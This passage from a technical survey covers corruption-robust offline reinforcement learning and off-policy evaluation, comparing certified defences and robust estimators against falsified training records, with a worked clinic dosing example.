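A small table shows why. Suppose the clinic sorts blood sugar into five ranges and uses four doses, which gives 20 range-dose pairs. Two meals a day for 1,500 days provide 3,000 transitions, 150 for each pair, and every meal has a reward of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can falsify 30 transitions. This would shift each average reward by at most 0.01 if the falsified transitions were spread evenly over the table. But if the attacker falsifies 30 transitions for one pair, a fifth of that pair's records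 are false. For a dose that succeeds half the time, the attacker can relabel 30 of its 75 failures as successes, which raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7.

Now suppose another dose for the same blood sugar range has a true average of 0.6. The clinic sees 0.7 and 0.6. Either the file is genuine and the first dose is better by 0.1, or someone has falsified 30 records and the first dose is worse by 0.1. The clinic can't tell from the file which is true, so any rule for choosing between the doses loses 0.1 per meal in one of the two cases. If the patients to be treated are always in this range, the loss over H meals is 0.1H.

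In general, the least visited of d pairs accounts for at most 1/d of the records, so the attacker can shift that pair's average by dε and cause a loss of dHε/2. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 pairs in this example, the attacker can rewrite every record of some pair. Collecting more days of data does not help, because the attacker can still change 1 per cent of the larger file, which is a fifth of the records for one pair. The limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner decides in advance how often the data should cover each pair.

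Returns here can be as large as H. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is of the order of dε.

This differs from estimating the average of a single distribution, where some estimators designed for corrupted data have error that does not grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the learner has to estimate many averages from one dataset, and the attacker needs to spoil only one of them.

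They leave open whether the growth with d is also unavoidable when the goal is only to evaluate a given policy. In the table, the attack shifts a policy's average reward per meal by 0.2 times the share of meals at which the policy uses the falsified pair. A policy that uses all 20 pairs equally often would gain 0.01, while one that uses the falsified pair at half of all meals would gain 0.1. The damage therefore depends on how much more often πe uses the pair than πb did, much as importance weights determined the damage in the earlier attacks.

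### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the limit in some respects. It works backwards from the last step of an episode:

1. Divide the transitions at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit a linear formula that predicts the reward from the features, using a regression method that a small share of false records cannot distort much.
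3. If the data do not cover the whole problem, subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each prediction. Cut off any value outside the possible range.
4. Choose the action with the highest remaining value in each state, and use that value as the value of the state.
5. Move one step earlier and repeat, predicting the reward plus the value of the next state.

The guarantee depends on coverage, which is measured by a number ξ. In the tabular case, ξ is the share of records belonging to the least visited state-action pair. With full coverage, the data contain some information about every direction in the feature space, and the method needs no allowance in its third step. It can also run without the value of ε if its regression method can. With unlimited data, the remaining error is then at most of order (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, where σ describes the random variation in rewards.

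Since ξ is at most 1/d, this matches the lower limit in d and ε but not in H. In the clinic, with ξ = 0.05, H = 2 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 2 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while the lower limit for the same table is only 0.2. Two meals cannot return more than 2 in total, so the guarantee is uninformative.

Full coverage is rare in practice, since doctors seldom try every dose in every condition. With partial coverage, the method guarantees only that the learned policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover reasonably well. In the tabular case, coverage depends on the largest ratio of how often the policy uses a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Under partial coverage, the error due to corruption grows with √ε instead of ε, so reducing the corruption from 1 per cent to a quarter of 1 per cent only halves this error.

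The √ε comes from the allowance for uncertainty. In the tabular setting, an earlier formula for learning by trial and error used an allowance proportional to ε/ν, where ν is the state-action pair's share of the data. Zhang and colleagues use √(ε/ν), which is better where data are scarce. With ε = 0.01 and a pair that has 0.1 per cent of the records, the earlier formula gives 10 and theirs gives 3.2. For a pair with 5 per cent of the records, the earlier formula is tighter, giving 0.2 where theirs gives 0.45. In a simulation with a million records, neither formula matched the attacker's largest possible distortion at all levels of coverage.

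The method needs the value of ε to set this allowance, and Zhang and colleagues prove that every method needs it when coverage is partial. Their proof uses a choice between two options, such as two doses, each given once. Suppose that 15 of 1,500 patients received dose A and all did well, while half of the other 1,485 did well on dose B. Dose A is better if the file is genuine, but an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the file could have rewritten all 15 results, in which case dose A might always fail.

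Any method that reliably finds the best dose in large clean files must choose A here, and in the second case it loses 0.5 per patient. A method given ε = 0.01 can disregard A, because the data cover it too poorly to support a guarantee. A clinic could soon learn which case holds by trying dose A on more patients, unless it has only old records. The user's estimate of ε therefore matters as much here as the estimate of k did for Panacea.

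### The size of the changes instead of their number

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the theory from linear formulas to function classes that could include neural networks. They also replaced ε with the cumulative corruption ζ. At each step of each trajectory, corruption can shift the expected sum of the reward and the value of the next state, and ζ is the total size of these shifts.

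Returns in their theory lie between 0 and 1, so each of the clinic's two daily meals can contribute up to 0.5. The new measure, ζ, is 15 if someone shifts the expected reward by the full 0.5 at 30 of the 3,000 meals, and it is also 15 if a drifting sensor shifts the expected reward by 0.005 at all 3,000. A count of false records would put corruption at 1 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

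Their attacker also acts while the data are being collected. If a sensor reports the wrong blood sugar and the patient's next dose depends on that report, the error changes the rest of the day's data. Those later steps do not add to ζ, because they are still genuine responses to the doses given and including them would count one fault several times.

The new method, like the old one, works backwards and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, but it gives less weight to records that are unlike the rest of the file. For record i, let uᵢ measure how much two candidate functions could disagree about this record while nearly agreeing on all the others. In a table, a pair with 150 records has a uᵢ of about 1/√150, or 0.08, and one with four records has about 0.5. The fitting procedure divides the squared error of each record by

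σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/λ),

where λ is a number that the user sets. (This σᵢ is unrelated to the variation in rewards.)

Each record's uncertainty depends on the weights of all the other records. Ye and colleagues therefore start with every σᵢ equal to 1, recompute every σᵢ, and repeat until no σᵢ² more than doubles from one round to the next.

In a plain table, this weighting leaves every average unchanged, because all records of a pair get the same weight. It matters when pairs share features, since a false record from a rare situation could then skew predictions for common ones too. The weighting limits that influence. Like Panacea's clipping, it restricts the records with the most leverage without trying to identify the false ones.

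Without weights, the uncertainty in the fitted function grows with √ζ. With them, the contribution of the corruption is proportional to λζ, so making λ inversely proportional to ζ keeps it under control. This is why the theory requires the user to know ζ. In linear problems with good coverage, the error is then of the order of

Hd^{3/2}/√n + dζ/n,

where n is the number of trajectories. The first term is the error from chance and the second comes from the corruption. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of the second term, even if it knows ζ. As long as ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption does not change the order of the total error.

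For the clinic, the second term is 20 × 15/1,500 = 0.2 for both the attack and the drifting sensor, which agrees with dε for the 30 falsified records. The previous partial-coverage result would give about 2. However, with only 1,500 days the first term is 4.6, more than any possible return, so the whole guarantee is still vacuous. Comparing 0.2 with 2 also overstates the improvement, because the form dζ/n assumes that the data cover the whole problem well, and Zhang and colleagues already had an error proportional to ε in that case. Ye and colleagues improve on earlier work by handling nonlinear functions and by keeping the corruption term proportional to ζ, multiplied by a coverage coefficient, when the data cover only the best policy.

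They tested a practical version on three simulated robots, Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with random or adversarial changes to rewards or to the robots' movements. It used the disagreement among ten neural networks as its measure of uncertainty. Its average score was 2,212.8, which was 104 per cent higher than the 1,083.6 for the same method without weights, and it scored higher in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption. About two thirds of the total gain came from Halfcheetah, and the improvement on Hopper was only 29 per cent. They tuned λ instead of calculating it from a known ζ, so the experiments support the weighting but not the formal guarantee.

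### COPA: a vote among separate policies

A clinic cannot use these error limits as a confidence lower bound, because they compare the learned policy with a best policy whose return is unknown, and they contain unspecified constants. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted guarantees that a user could calculate. Their method lets each trajectory affect only one of many policies, which limits its influence.

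The method first divides the trajectories into groups with a fixed formula. For video games, the formula adds up the brightness of every pixel in the trajectory and divides the sum by the number of groups, and the remainder determines the group. A trajectory's group depends only on its own contents, so adding a false trajectory cannot move any other to a different group. The method then trains one policy on each group with an ordinary learning algorithm. When deployed, it takes the action that receives the most votes from these policies.

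The margin of the vote determines how much corruption it takes to change the decision. Suppose 38 of 50 policies choose the low dose and 12 choose the high dose, a margin of 26. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so at worst it switches one vote to the high dose and reduces the margin by two. The decision therefore stays the same after up to 13 such changes, provided that ties go to the low dose. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the old and new trajectories may belong to different groups, so the decision stays the same after up to six replacements. These limits hold however extreme the false trajectories are, because each can affect only one vote.

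An attacker would concentrate on decisions where the vote is close, so one variant adds up the votes from several recent steps. Wu and colleagues give an example in which six policies split three to three at the current step, so one false trajectory could change the decision. Over the last seven steps, the votes total 36 to 6, and two false trajectories could not change the decision. Adding up votes helps only if the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. Another variant chooses the number of steps automatically.

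Wu and colleagues tested the method on two games, Freeway (crossing a road) and Breakout (returning a ball with a paddle), and on Highway, a driving simulation. The table gives results for simple voting with policies trained by DQN, a standard algorithm. The rewards are averages over 20 runs on clean data.

| Game | Changes tolerated on average, 30 groups | Changes tolerated on average, 50 groups | Reward with ordinary training | Reward with 50 groups |
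|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 4.4 | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The loss of reward in Breakout is uncertain because the results of ordinary training varied greatly between runs. Adding up votes over four steps clearly reduced the reward there, to 15.0, and also reduced it in Highway, to 13.4, because both games require quick changes of action.

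With 50 groups, no decision can tolerate more than 25 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. This limit is about 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway file, which is also the highest share that Wu and colleagues report for that game. More groups would raise the limit but leave less data for each policy. Even with 50 groups, the clinic's 1,500 days would give each policy only 30 days of data.

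The clinic could calculate these margins for any blood sugar reading in its records without treating anyone. But a stable decision isn't necessarily a good one, since 50 policies trained on too little data may all choose the same wrong dose.

### The reward certificate needs the environment

COPA also gives a lower limit on the total reward of a game. The algorithm starts with no corruption and plays the game once. It then raises the permitted number of changes until, at some step, an attacker could make a different action win the vote. From that point it follows both actions, which lead to different states and further branches. The lowest total reward across all branches is the certified limit for that number of changes.

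This certificate cannot be computed from logged data alone, because the algorithm has to carry out an action in the game or in an exact simulator to find out what follows it. The clinic would have to give its patients every dose that an attacker could induce, which is what off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but patients do not respond so predictably.

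Someone who can run a policy safely can measure its return directly, whatever happened to the training data. The certificate bounds how much worse the policy could have been if someone had altered a given number of trajectories before training. This is useful for comparing training methods on a file known to be clean, but a clinic with a suspect file cannot use it to determine how well its proposed policy will do.

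The number of branches grows so fast that Wu and colleagues shortened the games to 400 steps for Freeway and 75 for Breakout. Even without corruption, the voting policies then scored only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout, so losing one point in Breakout halved the reward.

### A later defence based on noise

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for this search by using differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a trained model from revealing who was in its data. The algorithm adds random noise to each training update, so that changing one record alters the probability of any resulting policy by only a limited factor. This factor increases as more records are changed.

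If returns lie between 0 and 1, the expected return after corruption is at least

e^{−ρ}(J(π) − τ),

where J(π) is the expected return after training on clean data. The numbers ρ and τ follow from the amount of noise and the number of changed records. When τ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half its return as long as ρ is no more than 0.69. Liu and colleagues get tighter limits from a variant called Rényi differential privacy. Their method also works when actions are continuous or have random results.

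They trained 50 noisy policies for each game and combined them by voting, as in COPA. The table compares the two methods on the same files, again with DQN.

| Game | Training | Reward on clean data | Changed trajectories tolerated on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | ordinary | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
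| Freeway | noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | ordinary | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

In Freeway, noise gives far more protection than COPA for about the same reward. In Breakout, its advantage at a similar reward is small (7.6 trajectories versus 6.6), and stronger protection greatly reduces the reward. With C51, another learning algorithm, the highest noise level reduced it from 389.3 to 102.7.

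In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues certify that total reward falls by less than half with 7.17 per cent of the Freeway trajectories corrupted, against 0.008 per cent for COPA. For Breakout, the figures are 2.05 and 0.0075 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the size of the datasets. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset had only 976 trajectories, and 0.008 per cent of that is less than one, so the COPA percentage must refer to the much larger dataset that Wu and colleagues used. In absolute terms, the new certificate tolerates about 70 corrupted trajectories against COPA's 10 for Freeway, and 75 against 16 for Breakout. This is still a clear improvement, especially as the new certificate covers the average over full games instead of one shortened game.

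The new certificate also requires running the policies in the environment to estimate J(π). Liu and colleagues played 500 games, ten with each of the 50 policies, and used the results to calculate a lower bound on J(π). Their formula assumes that all 500 results are independent, although ten games with the same policy are not fully independent. In the clinic, the equivalent would be to treat patients for 500 days with the policies whose safety is in doubt.

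## Lower bounds for extreme weights, 2020–2025

The reward certificates for voting policies require someone to run the policies, so a clinic with only old records still needs a bound based on importance weights. From 2020, several groups improved these bounds for data in which every record is genuine but a few weights are very large. Their methods reduce the influence of the largest weights, as a defence against false records must. But the proofs assume that every record came from πb, and most of the papers do not cover data that violates this assumption.

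### What large weights do to high confidence

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, asked how reliable IS is when the analyst knows only M, the average squared weight under πb. In the two-meal clinic M is 4, and every further meal doubles it. By Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, the IS estimate lies within √(M/(δn)) of J(πe) with probability at least 1 − δ. This error bound grows as a power of 1/δ, which is called polynomial concentration, whereas the bound from Hoeffding's inequality grows only with √ln(1/δ).

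With 1,500 records and M = 4, the allowance is 0.23 at δ = 0.05, which is large but usable. A clinic might want δ = 0.0001 if a wrong acceptance could kill someone. The allowance is then 5.2, more than five times the full range of J(πe), which lies between 0 and 1. Making δ 500 times smaller multiplies the allowance by 22. If the allowance depended on √ln(1/δ), it would grow by only 75 per cent.

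A better proof cannot remove the problem, because Metelli and colleagues showed that for every small δ there are two policies for which IS misses by about this much with probability at least δ. Their example relies on an outcome so rare that the logged data almost certainly lack it. For M = 4, n = 1,500 and δ = 0.0001, that outcome has a weight of about 6,700. If it appears once, the estimate is off by about 4.5, when outcomes range from −1 to 1.

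The result describes what can be guaranteed from M alone, which matters when the largest weight is unknown, infinite or extremely large. It is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses a bound on the largest weight. In the two-meal clinic no weight exceeds 9, and Hoeffding's allowance at δ = 0.0001 is 0.50.

### Power-mean weights

Metelli and colleagues then pulled each weight towards 1, its average under πb. They replace w with a weighted power mean of w and 1,

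((1 − λ)wˢ + λ)^{1/s},

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In 2021 they analysed s = −1, which gives w/(1 − λ + λw). However large w is, the result stays below 1/λ. They set λ to √(2 ln(1/δ)/(3Mn)), so a stricter δ means a stronger correction. For M = 4 and 1,500 records:

| λ | Weight 1 becomes | Weight 10 becomes | Weight 1,000 becomes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
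| 0 (plain IS) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.018 (δ = 0.05) | 1 | 8.6 | 52 | 55 |
| 0.032 (δ = 0.0001) | 1 | 7.8 | 30 | 31 |

The correction is smooth, unlike hard clipping, so a learning program can improve a policy by following the slope of the estimate. It also raises weights below 1 slightly, so the simple argument that clipping can only lower the average does not apply. The proof instead limits the bias to λM and adds it to the allowance for chance. The total is

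(2 + √3)√(2M ln(1/δ)/(3n)),

or 0.27 at δ = 0.05 and 0.48 at δ = 0.0001. At the usual 5 per cent, then, Chebyshev's 0.23 is slightly better, and the new method has the smaller allowance once δ is below about 0.03. In the four-meal clinic, where M is 16, the allowance at δ = 0.05 is 0.54, more than the expected return of 0.5. Clipping gave a bound of 0.329 there.

In *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, published four years later, the same three researchers (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) proved a limit on further improvement. For any estimator, there is a problem in which its error is at least √(M ln(1/δ)/(6n)) with probability δ or more, again for outcomes between −1 and 1, provided that M is at least 3 and δ is below 0.25. The proof uses two outcomes, one of which is so rare under πb that it is missing from the whole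 file with probability 2δ. The value of this rare outcome is either high or low. When it is missing, nobody can tell which, so every estimate is wrong in at least one case.

For M = 4 and 1,500 records, the limit is 0.036 at δ = 0.05 and 0.064 at δ = 0.0001. With returns from 0 to 1, the same construction gives half these values. For ten meals a day, M is 1,024 and the halved limit is 0.29, so a clinic that knew only M could not rule out an error of that size even if all 1,500 days of data were genuine. The power-mean allowance depends on M, n and δ in the same way as the limit but is about seven times as large. Metelli and colleagues also proved that WIS has the same polynomial weakness as IS once the file is large enough.

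### A real guarantee for WIS

Szepesvári, together with Kuzborskij, Vernade and György, had derived a lower bound for WIS in 2020 that avoids the informal use of Hoeffding's inequality. It covers problems with one decision per record and a reward of 0 or 1, where each context has exactly one right action, as when an image has one correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(πe) ≥ B(WIS − e) − √(x/2n), where x = ln(2/δ),

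and a negative difference in the brackets counts as 0.

The allowance e comes from the Efron–Stein approach, which measures how much an estimate depends on each record. Imagine drawing a fresh action for record k from πb while leaving the other records alone. WIS can change by at most the old record's share of the total weight plus the new one's share. Adding up the expected squares of these changes over all records gives V. Writing U for the average of V over the actions that πb might have taken in the logged contexts,

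e = √(2(V + U)(x + ½ ln(1 + V/U))).

The analyst can compute V and U by simulating actions, because this requires both policies' probabilities but no new rewards.

The factor B accounts for the bias of WIS, which arises because the sum of the weights varies. B is the reciprocal of the expected value of n/S, capped at 1, where S is the smallest sum left after removing one record's weight. It is close to 1 when the policies are alike and shrinks as they diverge. Multiplying by B lowers a small estimate by only a small amount, whereas subtracting a fixed allowance could reduce it to zero. The first version of the paper had a mistake in this part of the proof. Szepesvári and his co-authors later corrected it, and the experiments did not change.

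They tested the bound by using it to choose among three policies, one ideal and two learned from the data, and taking the policy with the highest lower bound. In a simulated problem with five actions and 5,000 records, the new bound selected a policy with an average reward of 1.000, the best available. A smoothed form of IS reached 0.710, and an approximate bound based on empirical likelihood reached 0.844. A Chebyshev bound for WIS was too loose to select any policy, even with 20,000 records. The new bound scored 0.90 or 0.91 on all eight real datasets, while the Chebyshev bound selected a policy on only one.

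However, choosing a good policy is easier than certifying its value. With M = 4, 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, V and U are each about 0.0067, so e is about 0.33. A WIS estimate of 0.44 would then give a lower bound below 0.08.

### Two ways to use logarithms

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived bounds for a whole family of modified weights and then looked for the member with the tightest one. When the bound used only the average and the average square of the weighted rewards, the best choice was to clip the weighted reward at 1/λ. When it used all higher powers as well, the result was a new estimator,

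LS = (1/n) Σ (1/λ) ln(1 + λwᵢgᵢ).

The paper uses costs between −1 and 0, so its upper bound on cost, with the sign reversed, is a lower bound on reward. With λ = 1/√n, the setting used in its evaluation tests, and n = 1,500 records, weighted returns of 1, 10 and 1,000 become 0.99, 8.9 and 127.

The lower bound is

J(πe) ≥ (exp(λLS − ln(1/δ)/n) − 1)/λ,

which is slightly higher than LS − ln(1/δ)/(λn). A short argument explains it. Multiply together the n factors 1 + λwᵢgᵢ. The records are independent, so the product has an expected value of (1 + λJ(πe))ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. Nothing in the argument requires a largest weight, and it works equally well when each record is a whole trajectory.

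In the four-meal clinic, with 1,500 days in the expected proportions, the bound is 0.388, compared with 0.329 for the best clipping threshold. With λ = 0.05, the bound would be 0.406. The clinic has to choose λ in advance, just as it would have to choose a clipping threshold.

Sakhi and colleagues used kropt, a classification dataset converted into one-decision records, to compare several bounds. The table shows how far each bound fell below the true average reward, as a fraction of that reward. Implicit exploration adds a constant to the logged probability in the denominator of the weight.

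| Records | Efron–Stein bound for WIS | Clipping, with measured variance | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

The Efron–Stein bound ranked last, consistent with the large e above. Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bound over about 500 other combinations of data and policies, and using it to choose a policy never led to one worse than πb in 110 selection tests.

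Some of these tests had noisy rewards. With a noise level of 0.2, the right action earned a reward 80 per cent of the time and each wrong action 20 per cent. These are the true probabilities for the new policy too, so the noise makes the problem harder without making any record false. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out another limit, that the guarantee for learned policies covers training on a single batch but not retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives.

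Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues put the logarithm outside the average in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. With the sign of λ reversed so that it is positive, their estimator is

LSE = −(1/λ) ln((1/n) Σ exp(−λwᵢgᵢ)).

An ordinary record contributes slightly less than 1 to the inner average, and a record with a very large weighted reward contributes almost 0. The estimate never exceeds the IS estimate.

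The main guarantee for the log-sum-exponential (LSE) estimator covers an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate from a finite set. The chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy in the set shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records, if the square of the weighted reward has a finite average. If only a lower power has a finite average, the shortfall shrinks more slowly. In a simulation with uncorrupted but unbounded rewards and 1,000 records, the mean squared error was 0.67 for LSE and 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing. It was 134 for hard clipping of the weights and 165 for power-mean weights, both of which limit the weights but not the rewards.

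Behnamnia and colleagues' weight correction is the only one in this section with a theorem about false rewards. Suppose the total variation distance between the logged and true reward distributions is T, on a scale from 0 to 2. With unlimited data, a shortfall of roughly λν/2 + 2T/λ remains, where ν is the average squared weighted reward. A larger λ reduces the damage from false rewards but increases the bias. In the two-meal clinic, treated as a single decision, ν is about 0.4. If 1 per cent of the rewards are false, T is at most 0.02, and even the best λ leaves a guaranteed shortfall of about 0.2. The theorem assumes that the contexts and actions are genuine, so it does not cover invented records.

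The experiments tested handwritten character recognition, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The researchers switched rewards with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Starting from an old policy with 79.4 per cent accuracy, LSE learned a policy with 88.3 per cent at the lower rate and 88.7 at the higher one, against 88.6 without noise. The switching must have turned only ones into zeros, because rewards switched in both directions with probability 0.5 would have carried no information. Turning ones into zeros at random lowers every policy's average reward by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the results are less impressive than they look. They also don't show how LSE would perform against an attacker, who would choose which rewards to change.

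Errors in the logged probabilities reduced accuracy more. With the strongest random distortion, LSE's accuracy fell to 82.2 per cent, which was still the best result. The accuracy of a learning method based on WIS fell to 27.0 per cent.

### Adding one record with a very large weight

The effect of a false record follows from these papers' formulas, though none of the papers calculates it. The table starts from 1,500 genuine records with M = 4 and an estimate of 0.44, as in the two-meal clinic, and adds one false record with a return of 1. A wrongly logged probability could produce any of the weights in the table. The value of λ is 0.018 for power-mean weights and 0.026 for the two logarithmic methods.

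| Estimator | Rise with weight 10 | Rise with weight 900 | Rise with weight 59,049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 0.006 | 0.60 | 39 |
| WIS | 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Power-mean weights | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.19 |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Power-mean weights and LSE limit the damage from a false record, however large its weight. Under logarithmic smoothing, the damage grows without limit, but very slowly. The bound subtracts about 0.077 for sampling error at δ = 0.05, and one false record with a weight above about 740 cancels that margin. In the 2020 grid-world, where the largest weight was probably around 5 × 10³⁰, a single record could raise the estimate by 1.7. An attacker would still need a weight of at least about 8,000 to get the worse policy accepted, compared with 880 for WIS.

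Limiting how much each false record can raise the estimate is not enough if there are several. With power-mean weights, each false record can add up to 1/(λn) to the estimate. Both this amount and the allowance for error shrink as 1/√n, so eight such records can add more than the allowance at δ = 0.05, whether the file holds 1,500 genuine records or 150,000. For LSE, k false records can raise the estimate by up to about ln(1 + k/n)/λ, which is 0.39 for 15 records. A larger λ would reduce this, as a lower clipping threshold does in Panacea, but would also reduce the estimate on genuine data.

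Often the analyst cannot compute M and has to choose λ from the data, which might give an attacker another way to affect the bound. The 2021 paper solves an equation for λ that uses the average squared weight after a stronger correction. When n = 1,500, one false record can contribute at most 1.3 per cent of the required total, so it barely changes λ. With λ chosen from the data, the guarantee requires a larger file, and the error probability doubles to 2δ.

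The Efron–Stein bound reacts differently because a dominant record inflates V. For one-decision records with the same M and WIS estimate, one false record raises the bound by at most about 0.006, which happens at a weight of about 30. A weight above about 60 lowers the bound, and a weight of 900 reduces it to 0. The attack that defeated the WIS test in 2020 would therefore lead this test to reject the policy. Fifty false records with weights of 30 would still raise the bound by more than 0.15, because none of them dominates the total.

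### The worst case over nearby distributions

In distributionally robust evaluation, an analyst leaves the weights unchanged and reports the lowest expected return among all distributions close to the data. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) apply this to long decision processes with a finite number of states in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, they consider all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the recorded pairs of action and next state. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. An algorithm then works backwards through the decisions to find the worst case. The method corrects for how often each policy visits a state, so it avoids the long products of ratios that make trajectory weights extremely large.

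Wang and colleagues designed the distance to cover both chance and a change in the environment, such as a vaccine tested on young people and then given to the elderly. They assume that the logged trajectories are genuine. A wide enough radius would also cover false transitions, but the radius needed depends on how many records each state has. One false record moves a quarter of the probability in a state with four records, but only a six-hundredth in a state with 600. The set doesn't cover false rewards at any radius, because it describes only actions and next states.

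Whether a lower bound covers false records depends on the choice of distance. Over 100 days from the two-meal clinic, in the expected proportions, the weighted returns average 0.44. If someone replaces a day of two low doses with an impossible one whose weighted return is 900, the average jumps to 9.44. Total variation distance, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. Replacing one record in 100 moves 0.01 of the probability, so the genuine file is within 0.01 of the false one. The worst case within that radius moves 1 per cent of the probability from the highest value to 0, which lowers the average to 0.439, just below the genuine 0.44.

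A likelihood-based radius instead admits every distribution under which the observed records are not too improbable. The genuine distribution gives the impossible day a probability of zero, so the logarithm of the likelihood is minus infinity and no finite radius admits it. With the radius that Szepesvári and his co-authors describe for 95 per cent confidence, every admitted distribution gives the impossible day a probability of at least 0.00057. That day alone then contributes 0.52 to the average, and the supposed worst case is about 0.96, more than twice the genuine average. The empirical-likelihood bound in their experiments also requires the weights to average 1, which would limit the day's contribution to 1. Some related distances reverse the two distributions in the definition and allow an observed record to have a probability of zero, so the analyst has to check the exact definition.

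Allowing for replaced records in this way lowers the bound even when every record is genuine, in addition to the reduction for chance. In the four-meal clinic, setting the top 1 per cent of weighted returns to 0 removes the returns from every day with four high doses and from about a third of the days with three, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.38.

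## Medians and trimmed means in place of averages, 2023–2026

If the largest 1 per cent of weighted returns are set to zero, it no longer matters how large a few false ones are. Two older estimators have the same property. Median-of-means averages small groups of values and takes the median of those averages, and the trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme values at both ends. From 2023, several groups used such estimators to evaluate or learn policies from unreliable rewards. Importance weights are harder to handle because a rare but genuine trajectory can have the most extreme value in the logged data.

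### Twenty weighted returns, two of them false

In a 20-day sample from the two-meal clinic, 13 days have two low doses and a weighted return of 0.125, six have one high dose and a return of 0.9, and one has two high doses and a return of 1.8. The average is 0.441, close to the true value of 0.44. If someone replaces one 0.125 and one 0.9 each with 9, the largest value possible here, the average rises to 1.29.

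For median-of-means, the clinic randomly divides the values into K groups of equal size and takes the median of the group averages. One split into five groups of four gives averages of 0.32, 2.54, 0.51, 0.54 and 2.54, so the median is 0.54. It would still be 0.54 if the false values were 9 million, because only two of the five groups contain them. In the worst case, every false value lands in a different group, so the method tolerates any number of false values below K/2.

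To compute the trimmed mean, the clinic sorts the values, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end removes both false values and gives 0.47. If a third 9 replaced another 0.125, one false value would remain and the trimmed mean would be 1.03.

| Method | False values it withstands | Genuine list | With two false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
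| Median of 5 group averages | 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Median of all 20 values | 9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean, 2 dropped at each end | 2 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Trimmed mean, 4 dropped at each end | 4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The false values still have some effect, because they take the places of genuine ones. On the genuine list, trimming two values from each end drops the 1.8 and a 0.9. After the attack, it drops the two false values and keeps the 1.8. The median of all 20 values in the table gives stronger protection, withstanding nine false ones, but it is only 0.13, because most days have a small weighted return and a few large returns make up much of the mean.

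### How the settings determine the width

If genuine values have standard deviation σ, the average of n of them typically misses the true mean by σ/√n. Median-of-means splits the n values into K groups, so each group average uses only n/K values and typically misses by σ√(K/n). Taking the median removes much of this error when the data are genuine. But false values can shift the median to a higher-ranked group average, and the shift is larger when the group averages are more spread out.

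To withstand a share ε of false records, the number of groups K must exceed 2εn. Each group then has fewer than 1/(2ε) values, so the group averages have a standard deviation of at least about σ√(2ε). More data of the same quality cannot reduce the error below this scale.

The trimming share t has a similar effect. A theorem in *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) limits the trimmed mean's error, for data whose extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, to

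σ/(1 − 2t) × (√(4 ln m / n) + 4t√(6 ln m)),

with probability at least 1 − 4/m². Here σ measures how far such values can spread, t must be at least ε, and m is any number from n upwards. With m = n = 1,500, trimming 1 per cent at each end gives 0.41σ, about two thirds of which comes from the trimming. Trimming 5 per cent gives 1.6σ. An analyst who overstates ε to be safe therefore pays for it directly.

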